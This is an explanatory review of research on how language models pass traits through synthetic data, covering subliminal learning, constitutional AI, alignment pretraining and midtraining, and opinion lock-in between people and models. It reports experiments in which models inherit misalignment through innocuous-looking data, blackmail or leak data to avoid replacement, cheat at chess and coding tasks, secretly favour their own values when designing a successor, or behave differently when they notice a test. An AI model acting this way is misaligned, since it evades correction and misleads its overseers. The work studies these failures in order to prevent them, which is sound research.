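These tests reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers, so asking more questions helped more than a better judge would. A judge's bias largely cancels out in the comparison if it is the same before and after training. A single overall score could hide a change, because the drift was concentrated in certain behaviours, such as seeking more resources than a task required.

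Kaplan also found that a model can pass such a test after its tendencies have shifted. One of the two models, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, reasons step by step before it answers. When up to three-quarters of the advice it was trained on was harmful, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan caused this drift with harmful advice, not with a model's own outputs, but the problem would affect any comparison of successive generations. A developer who tests each generation only with reasoning on could miss drift that appears when a customer turns reasoning off to save money.

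## Can traits pass through data that never mentions them?

In most of the experiments described so far, the trait was visible in the training text, so a filter could in principle remove the examples that contained it, such as flattering answers. But a model can also pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, such as lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported and named this effect in language models. *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

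### Owls and lists of numbers

The researchers took a language model and told one copy, the teacher, that it loved owls. The teacher then continued lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384. They threw out every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about owls.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release, gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The student named its teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 percent of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite named the same one 12 percent of the time, so training on numbers alone does not explain the change. Preferences also passed through computer code.

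Misalignment also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher write number lists, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the lists still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. In a more realistic version, the teacher had been fine-tuned on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in general. It wrote step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only those that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers, trained in the same way, did not.

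The filters might have missed some hint of the trait. To check, Cloud and colleagues read many examples themselves and asked language models to find the trait in the data, but neither approach reliably detected it. Showing a model the examples in its prompt, without training on them, did not bring out the trait either.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a student and a teacher that start as the same model. Suppose the student still has the original parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the teacher's differ by a small change $D$, a list with one entry per parameter. For any input, let $J$ be a table of how sensitive each output score is to each parameter. The teacher's scores then differ from the student's by about $JD$.

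If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between the scores, its parameters change by

$$S = \eta\, J^{\mathsf T} J D$$

Here $\eta$ is a positive number that sets the step size. $J^{\mathsf T}$ is $J$ with its rows and columns swapped, and it converts differences in scores back into changes in parameters. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) presents the argument in this form.

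To compare the two changes, multiply their matching entries and add up the results. This inner product is positive if the changes point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in broadly opposite ones. For $D$ and $S$ it is

$$D^{\mathsf T} S = \eta\, D^{\mathsf T} J^{\mathsf T} J D = \eta\, \lVert JD \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The last expression is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher. The argument holds for any input, including a list of numbers or random noise. If the teacher came from one small training step towards liking owls, then $D$ is the direction that increases this liking fastest, and a student step with a positive inner product with $D$ increases it too.

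A model with only two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. Suppose its liking for owls equals $a$, and the score that shapes its number lists equals $a + b$. Training the teacher to like owls raises $a$, and therefore its number score, by 0.1. With $\eta = 0.5$, training a student to imitate only the number score raises both of its parameters by 0.05. The student's number score now matches the teacher's, and its liking for owls has risen half as much as the teacher's.

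Suppose a student with a different origin still has a liking for owls of $a$, but its number score is $b - a$. To raise that score by 0.1, training lowers $a$ by 0.05 and raises $b$ by 0.05, so the same numbers make this student like owls less.

### From one step to many

In an online discussion of the paper, Cloud and colleagues noted that the theorem assumes a single training step for each model, direct matching of output scores and no filtering, whereas their language models took many steps and learned from filtered text. One reader objected that an effect that is "never negative" could still be too small to matter. The researchers agreed that they would not have predicted their results from the theorem alone, but argued that ruling out movement away from the teacher was still informative.

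Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated one of the original experiments 100 times with small networks. The teacher and student started from the same random parameters, and each had ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits. The student saw only images of random noise and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs. It then read digits with 55 percent accuracy on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

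About four-fifths of the student's training steps pointed towards better digit reading, but only very slightly. Because the direction was consistent, these small effects added up to the student's ability to read digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from every step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive the theorem's result a second way. They find that a helpful component persists over many steps, although the strict guarantee does not. Zhang and Chen find that students improve as the teacher moves away from the shared start, but only up to a point. If the teacher moves too far, the sensitivities in $J$ no longer describe it well.

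A shared start isn't always enough, either. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse pictures of trousers and sandals while still reading digits correctly, then had students match only the digit scores. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, passed on practically none of the confusion, while a small, simpler network passed on about 40 percent of it. In the formula, a change that doesn't affect the imitated outputs makes $JD$ zero, so the student has nothing to learn from.

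### What the student picks up

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the leading explanation of how language models pass on traits through data that never mentions them. As a language model processes text, its internal activity at each point is a long list of numbers. Researchers can push the model towards a trait by adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to this activity. Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to love cats affects the teacher model much as a steering vector would, and that training a student model on numbers the teacher generated gives the student a similar vector.

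They tested this in both the teacher and the student. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers almost completely stopped the trait from passing. Reversing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the trait.

This helps explain why some traits don't pass from teacher to student. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the teacher's vector directly to the model didn't change its preferences, and no student acquired a preference for those animals. It also explains why it matters whether the teacher and student share an origin, since different models represent the same concept by different vectors.

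A single vector may not cover everything, though. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, whose team includes three of the original researchers, tested more complicated traits:

| What the teacher had learned | What the student trained on | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| To count letters accurately | Answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% for the original model |
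| To answer in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | Number lists | 23.5% in French | 0% if the name is a man's |
| To cheat at computer chess | Number lists | Cheated in 58.3% of games | 10.9% for the original model |

The best steering vector found for letter counting reached only 48.8 percent, and the best instruction reached 29.8 percent. A student model also partly learned to predict the outputs of a randomly generated network, a skill the original model could not have had.

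The chess result is closest to the concerns about values, because cheating is a way of pursuing a goal. But in both the chess experiment and the French one in the table, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, not just from the text it wrote. Developers do use such probabilities in distillation. When the researchers used only the written text for the French rule, they needed 50 times as many number lists, and the effect was weaker. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer is possible, but do not establish how much it matters in commercial training.

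### A topic without the attitude

The transfer is often imprecise. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much training a student on a teacher's data raised the probability of the teacher's favourite and of 29 alternatives. In 75 percent of 900 tests, at least one alternative gained more than the favourite. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald.

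The student may not even share the teacher's attitude. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers that loved or hated something, then asked the students what they loved:

| Topic | Named it after a loving teacher | Named it after a hating teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 42% | 39% |
| Crimson | 65% | 3% |
| Owls | 9% | 0% |

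A teacher that hated cats made its students far more likely to say they loved cats than the original model, which named cats in 8 percent of answers. When asked which animal they hated, one of the three students named cats 60 percent of the time, and the other two almost never did. But the teacher's attitude clearly mattered for crimson.

This makes it hard to predict what would happen to values. If a moral view passed from teacher to student the way the cat trait did, a teacher strongly opposed to gambling could produce a student that brings up gambling more often but approves of it. None of these experiments tested a moral view, and Cloud and colleagues tried and failed to transmit a tendency to seek wealth.

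### When the effect fails

The effect usually fails when the two models have different origins. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not those of Qwen2.5. Preferences also did not pass between GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, even though all three divide text into tokens the same way. They did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model.

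Dubiński and colleagues saw the same limit with letter counting. A Nemotron model trained on the answers of a Qwen teacher skilled at the task scored 9.5 percent, against 9.3 percent for one whose teacher had no special skill. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 81 percent.

This limit has exceptions. The *Nature* version says that "behaviourally matched" models can also pass on traits, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered many subjects.

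The effect also depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning in three models.

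Even with LoRA, the result depended on the prompt. Students trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50 percent of their answers when the test used the same instruction. Without it, they mentioned wolves in 13 percent, close to the original model's 9 percent.

"Artifact" may be too strong a word, because the digit readers showed the effect without add-ons. Training all parameters therefore doesn't always prevent it. The most reliable results with language models come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Nief and colleagues could not examine because its method is secret. Still, their findings are a good reason not to assume that hidden traits pass easily in large-scale training.

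These limits suggest that hidden traits are more likely to pass between models in the same family, when a company fine-tunes one copy of a model and uses that copy's answers to fine-tune another. NVIDIA uses a Qwen model to rewrite documents for its Nemotron models. Because the Qwen and Nemotron models have different origins, hidden traits should rarely pass between them, although visible habits still can. Hidden traits should also rarely pass from an older model to its successor if the successor starts from random parameters.

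### Checking the data and checking its source

Content filters detect meaning, so they can confirm that a dataset never mentions owls, but they can't rule out that training on it will change a model's preferences. Selecting correct answers doesn't solve this problem, since misalignment still passed to the model in the experiment where every mathematics solution was correct.

Traits may still pass when a model only paraphrases text written by people. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained student models on a teacher model's faithful paraphrases. Despite aggressive filtering, two of five animal preferences passed strongly, two weakly and one not measurably. They tested only GPT-4.1 nano and could not completely rule out subtle differences in meaning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed in all eight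 of its new tasks, including mathematical reasoning.

The student moves towards its teacher, whatever the teacher is like. In the formula, $D$ runs from the shared starting point to the teacher, and no term represents human behaviour. This helps keep the student close to human values if the teacher is close to them, but if the teacher has drifted, the student can inherit the drift from text that looks harmless. Whether the inherited trait then grows over further rounds depends largely on how developers train the models.

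*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* concludes that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and training data came from, as well as how models behave. Other researchers are looking for traces that a content filter misses. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the parameter changes a dataset would cause correlate with the teacher's steering vector, which could help auditors before any training begins. Amjith and colleagues identified the trait of nearly every trained student from the changes in its parameters. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes a method that detects and blocks the transfer of traits without making the student worse at its task.

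Researchers developed these methods mostly on traits that a single word can name, such as "cat" or "purple".

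## Can developers teach human values with synthetic data?

Developers can also put values into synthetic data on purpose. The AI researcher Beren Millidge made the optimistic case for this in *Alignment in the Age of Synthetic Data* (May 2024). Nobody has read most of the web text that models learn from. But developers design the process that generates synthetic data and could in principle inspect it, so they can decide what a model learns about right and wrong.

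Millidge imagines developers generating examples of good conduct in many situations, testing the model on new situations, and adding examples wherever it goes wrong. They would also leave dangerous information and bad behaviour out of the training data. The resulting model would be very skilled, but a clever prompt couldn't bring out what it had never learned. Millidge even suggests that nobody could talk such a model into other values, because it couldn't represent them.

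This plan combines adding good examples with removing bad ones, and later experiments support the adding much better than the removing.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic had already used a model's own writing to teach it how to behave. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told it to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then told it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it advised against hacking the wifi.

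The researchers repeated this cycle several times for each answer, each time drawing a random principle from a short list they called a constitution. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final versions. In a second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a model judged which fitted a principle better. The researchers used these judgements to train a preference model, which scored answers during reinforcement learning.

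About ten principles replaced the tens of thousands of human judgements about harm that were previously needed, though people still judged helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human judgements of harm, which is some evidence that the method moved the model toward what people approve of. But the researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the ratings partly reflect Anthropic's view of a good answer.

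In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the reasons behind its principles. Claude models use this document to write training conversations, write answers that fit it, and rank possible answers. Anthropic can train later versions of Claude on this material.

### Alignment pretraining

By the time such training begins, a model has already learned from a great deal of text about how AI systems behave, including many stories in which they turn on people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text makes a model behave badly when it acts as an AI assistant. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI.

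The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most documents about AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, that described AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a choice between two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' specification, or secretly loyal to its own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. This table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on those questions:

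| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 13% | 9% |

The good examples cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent, and 60 to 70 percent of that advantage over the ordinary model remained after post-training. Removing text about AI helped much less, and most of the benefit disappeared after post-training. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the good examples, an AI considers the harmful action and rejects it. Keeping a model ignorant of such dilemmas doesn't make it good. This counts against the sheltered upbringing that Millidge proposed.

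After post-training, the model that had read bad examples throughout its training behaved better than the ordinary model. But when the researchers added bad examples only at the very end of pretraining, the model still chose the misaligned action 46 percent of the time after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

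In an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one reader suspected that much of the benefit came from the documents' similarity to the test questions. The reader also guessed that the content of the documents mattered more than when they appeared in training.

Misaligned choices also fell from 40 to 6 percent on the 1,503 questions without matching documents, so the model hadn't simply memorised answers. But those questions had the same format and dealt with similar dilemmas. The guess about timing was largely right. When the good examples were added only in the last billion tokens, using about a tenth as much synthetic text, 15 percent of choices were misaligned after post-training, compared with 13 percent when the examples appeared throughout.

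Other results suggest that the documents taught the model how to act in particular dilemmas more than they gave it a good character. Fiction, including classic novels rewritten with a loyal AI companion, worked poorly. Scores on standard personality traits such as agreeableness barely changed. The documents also lowered average performance on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

A model can also score low on this test without special documents. OLMo 2, an ordinary open model of similar size, chose the misaligned action 8 percent of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. Its training differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

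### OpenAI's test on a larger model

Each test question in *Alignment Pretraining* describes a situation and offers two answers, but a commercial model holds long conversations and carries out tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an attempt to extend the benefits to these settings. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and post-training.

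OpenAI used three copies of a model about the size of its o4-mini, which reasons before it answers. The first copy trained on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, or about 340 million tokens. The second trained on the same number of documents about badly behaved AI, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

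| Type of test | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The questions from *Alignment Pretraining* | Good examples helped and bad ones hurt, but by less than in the original study |
| Chat | Deceiving users, blackmail, following OpenAI's rules | Good and bad examples mostly had similar effects, and neither did worse than no documents |
| Carrying out tasks | Secretly breaking rules, cheating on impossible coding problems | No significant difference on average |

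The effect was weaker on tests that were less like the documents. Surprisingly, in the chat tests, training on documents about badly behaved AI seemed to help about as much as training on documents about well-behaved AI. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment more prominent as a topic. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code also improved most of the chat scores, whereas refusal rates fell in the self-training experiments.

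OpenAI calls these results preliminary and says the method might still work. It tried only one kind of document, may have used too few, and added them at only one point in training. It also warns that such documents could raise scores by making models better at noticing tests. Higher scores for that reason would not mean the models had acquired the value.

### Reasons, demonstrations and later training

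Leaving out safety training kept OpenAI's comparison clean, but the documents may need that training to work. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) combined documents explaining a set of principles with fine-tuning on conversations that followed those principles. They then put the model in charge of a company's email, where it learned that it might be replaced and had the chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data.

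With both kinds of training, misaligned behaviour fell from 68 to 5 percent in one Qwen model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Neither kind alone lowered the rates nearly as much, and fine-tuning only on conversations that spelled out the reasoning left them at 48 and 14 percent. But with far more of these conversations, the second model did almost as well without the documents.

Anthropic obtained similar results with its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters cut the rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65 to 19 percent. Unlike OpenAI's documents, this material described a whole character and the reasons for its choices.

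Reasons also mattered in training conversations. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests, its rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to 3 percent. Training on about 3 million tokens of conversations in which an AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma cut the rate to around 1 percent, although the tests put the AI itself in the dilemma. The most important step in making these conversations was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution, and without that step the rate was 19 percent.

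The improvements from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when later training pushes against them.

The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign ships' crews to trading runs. Documents totalling 190 million tokens described clerks who follow a charter that shares out work by fixed rules, regardless of price. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price both favoured the same crew. When the two later favoured different crews, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit, the model followed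 the charter 13 percent of the time.

In conversation, the second model endorsed the charter about as much as the first, so anyone who only asked about its values would have missed the change. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a related problem with Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. Early versions could list the values in their training documents before they reliably acted on them.

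The charter experiment also gives some evidence on whether a model will apply principles to cases nobody demonstrated. The documents covered seven clauses, but the fine-tuning examples used only five. The model followed the other two clauses 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had never read about the charter. The gap was smaller for a second model, at 37 against 26 percent. Both models followed the two clauses less often when Baines and colleagues used general descriptions instead of documents that showed AI clerks applying those clauses.

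A value can weaken even if later training doesn't oppose it, as refusals did in the self-training experiments. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small Llama model on about 3,000 documents to teach it compassion for animals. It scored 77 percent on their test, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers. The documents contained far more text than the questions and answers, so format may not explain the whole difference. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction training.

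By contrast, the good behaviour in *Alignment Pretraining* survived 728 million tokens of unrelated training. This may be because Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of documents, roughly a thousand times as much as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used. Developers may be able to make a value last by repeating it enough. But a commercial model goes through a great deal of later training, and rewards for winning users' approval could act like the 164 examples that favoured profit.

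### Could the documents backfire?

Even if the method works on today's models, it might fail on more capable ones. The essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire* (2026) argues that such models may recognise the documents as fabricated, since no other text refers to the events in them. A model that understands its own situation would then have to make sense of why its developers gave it a false picture of the world, which is that they didn't trust it. It could draw on human stories about children who rebel after discovering that their parents lied to them. A model that took on this character might deceive its developers, who might find it hard to notice.

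The essay calls this speculative, and commenters dispute several steps in its argument. One reader saw no reason for a model that starts with good values to resent its training more than a model that gets its values only in post-training. The reader also cited a 2025 experiment by Slocum and colleagues, in which the reliability of a document's source made little difference to whether a model absorbed its content. The essay's author replied that the same experiment found implanted beliefs to be brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world. The experiment also used about 20 million tokens, far fewer than alignment pretraining.

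Another reader argued that to be suspicious, a model would have to understand its situation while it was reading the documents, or recall them in detail much later. By then it would have trained on many other kinds of synthetic text, so it would have little reason to single these out. The author replied that these documents differ from exercises meant to improve a model's skills because they make claims about the world.

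The participants agreed on one remedy, telling the model that the documents are synthetic and what they are for. The first reader doubted that this would make the documents less effective. None of the participants had tested it, but Kutasov and colleagues found that openly fictional stories reduced misaligned behaviour, so a document doesn't always have to pass as real to work.

The objection therefore applies mainly to documents that make false claims, such as an imaginary news report about an AI that chose honesty or an invented institutional report. Brazilek and Tidmarsh built their documents from a list of 50 institutions and found appeals to trusted ones especially effective. The objection doesn't apply to an explanation of what developers want and why. The essay recommends Claude's constitution as an honest alternative because the constitution sets out principles without trying to change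 what Claude believes about the world.

### What people write and what people endorse

People write many things they wouldn't defend. Suppose that 70 out of 100 people would tell a friend that a dull novel is good, but 90 of the same 100 say they want an adviser who tells the truth. A model that imitates people would praise the novel 70 percent of the time. If developers trained it on examples of tactful honesty, it might do so only 5 percent of the time. The model would then act less like people typically do, but much more like the adviser most of them say they want.

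A similar change happens in the experiment with the company email. Fear of death is common throughout human writing, and a model that imitates a person facing replacement may well resist. The principles Li and colleagues taught explain how such fear can distort judgement, and draw on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. A model that absorbs them becomes less like most people, which many people would presumably welcome in a machine they might need to switch off.

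But the method works for whatever values its users choose. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained one copy of a model on documents that attributed an AI's tastes in cheese to a belief in affordability, and another copy on documents that attributed the same tastes to a love of America. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which an AI expressed those tastes, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterward, the first copy's answers favored cheaper art and transport, while the second's expressed more pro-American political opinions. Inspecting the conversations alone would not have revealed either value, because they were only about cheese.

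Like selection by users or reward models, this method moves a model toward the preferences of whoever is in charge of it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose compassion for animals, and people disagree about how much weight that value deserves. Their documents consistently showed kindness to animals leading to better results, such as greater efficiency, although the researchers acknowledge that the two can conflict. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the right answer to the question about designing a successor is to follow the developers' specification, so a model could score perfectly while serving a company whose specification most people would reject. Tice and colleagues accept that bad actors could use such techniques, and they leave open which values AI systems should have.

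Bai and colleagues argue that developers can't avoid choosing principles for an AI system, even if the principles stay hidden. Writing them down at least makes the choice visible. Outsiders can read and criticise a short list of principles, which nobody could do with tens of thousands of separate ratings. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their own principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and say that a wider group should redevelop them.

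More contributors have taken part since then, but the company still decides. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names five people and "several Claude models" as authors, along with many other contributors. Anthropic also asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback, and it warns that Claude's behaviour may not match the document.

One reason for such a gap is that models write more training examples than anyone can read. Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million documents. Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and the model began asking even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example looked reasonable, but the dataset as a whole taught the model always to ask. The team now has a model search large batches of examples for such patterns before training. This search might not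 catch a trait that the model being trained picks up from the model that wrote the examples, if the text shows no visible sign of it.

Claude drafts many of Anthropic's training examples and revises them using a constitution that Claude models helped to write. The constitution gives every generation the same point of reference, but a model interprets it and could pass a consistent misreading into the next generation's training data. People outside the company would be more likely to notice such a misreading if they regularly judged the finished model's answers. To learn what people endorse, and not only what pleases them at first, developers would have to recruit judges who disagree with one another and let them hear the opposing arguments before they decide.

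## Are people's writing and opinions moving toward the models'?

Outside judges and people who write new training data can help correct a model's mistakes only if they haven't picked up the same mistakes from it. The earlier calculations, in which fresh human data kept a model's error small, assumed that human answers stay centred on the same point. But hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots, and some of what they write afterwards may reflect what a model told them.

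### When people and models both move

Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures some opinion. People's average is $h$ and the model's is $m$. In each round, people move a fraction $b$ of the way toward the model, and retraining on human text moves the model a fraction $a$ of the way toward people:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + b\,(m_t - h_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = m_t + a\,(h_t - m_t)$$

Each round multiplies the gap between them by $1-a-b$. The quantity $ah + bm$ never changes, so both end up at

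$$\frac{a\,h_0 + b\,m_0}{a+b}$$

If people start at 40 and the model at 60, with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, the results are:

| Round | People | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 1 | 42 | 50 | 8 |
| 2 | 42.8 | 46 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 43.1 | 44.4 | 1.3 |
| Limit | 43.3 | 43.3 | 0 |

The human data mostly corrected the model, but people also moved 3.3 points. A developer who compared the two in each round would see the gap close and might attribute all of the change to the model. If people moved as fast as the model, the two would meet at 50. In both cases, Campedelli's measure of drift would fall to zero if researchers compared the model with people's current behaviour. People's movement could be an improvement, since people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, but the size of the gap doesn't show whether they did.

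The example assumes that people have no lasting preferences of their own. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, analyse what happens when they do. Each author has a preferred style $r$ and settles at $(1-\lambda)\,r + \lambda q$, where $q$ is the model's style and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the author conforms to it. For two equally large groups that prefer 20 and 80 on some scale, their formulas give:

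| Conformity and type of model | Model | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups 0.5, model fixed at 60 | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| Both groups 0.5, model retrained on everyone | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| Both groups 0.5, each person's model retrained on that person | 20 or 80 | 20 | 80 |
| First group 0.8, second group 0.2, model retrained on everyone | 68 | 58.4 | 77.6 |

When people conform to the model equally, retraining it on everyone brings the average back to 50, but the groups are still only half as far apart as they would like to be. When some people conform less than others, the average moves to 68, because those who resist the model have more influence on what it learns. Personal models fully preserve the difference between the groups, but they show each person only their own style.

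Thejaswi and colleagues also show that writers may conform more than is good for the group, because standard prose benefits the person who writes it while everyone loses some variety. Their model covers style, not opinions, and they did not fit it to data, so it shows what could happen but not how fast.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) predict that feedback between people and models will lead a population to settle on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly change, a worse outcome than a gradual shift.

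In their mathematical model, one AI and $N-1$ people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which people then combine with their own measurements. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from these updated beliefs and counts the same evidence again.

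Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the AI's. The AI's belief goes out to $N-1$ people and comes back from all of them, so a round trip multiplies the weight of old evidence by

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If this number is above 1, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so early errors become permanent. If it is 1 or less, the group converges on the truth. With 100 people, both weights need to be only slightly above 0.1 for lock-in to occur.

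That threshold seems low because it assumes that the AI treats 100 users as 100 separate sources of evidence. If the AI counted their views as one averaged opinion, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$, and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows.

The theorem also doesn't establish how wrong the group will be. The final belief is a weighted average of everyone's measurements, in which the early ones count most. In a large group, independent errors mostly cancel, so the belief could be only slightly wrong, though people would hold it with far too much confidence. An error that everyone shared at the start would not cancel.

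Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with GPT-4.1 nano, which played both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions from a Reddit debate forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, their opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the average started near the middle and ended around 0.9. Simple averaging would probably have kept it near the middle, so the language model may have pushed opinions to the extreme. Real people might not do the same, since they also encounter new evidence and talk to one another.

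The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models on one website over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, kept those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. The concepts became less varied over time among GPT-4 users but more varied among GPT-3.5 users.

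If the hypothesis is right, variety should also start to fall faster when a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaces an old one. On the main measure, this happened at all three replacements in the data. But when the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant loss, neither of them the main one.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why variety dropped. The messages show what people asked about, which may differ from what they believe. A new version could also change how people use a chatbot even if it learned nothing from them, so the drops don't establish that the full loop exists.

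### Changes in writing and speech

The evidence on style is stronger, but much of it concerns text that people wrote with a model's help. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reviews studies in which people's Reddit posts, news articles and essays became more alike after a model polished them. The polished texts also contained fewer clues to the author's age, personality and politics. In other experiments, people who used ChatGPT to think of ideas came up with more ideas, and more detailed ones, but the ideas were more similar from person to person.

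These results don't show that people themselves have changed, since someone who lets a model polish every email may speak exactly as before. Whether or not they have, the text becomes a less independent source of training data, and it adds to the pages that models write almost entirely. Developers can still get independent data by asking people to write or speak without a model, but only if people's own habits haven't changed.

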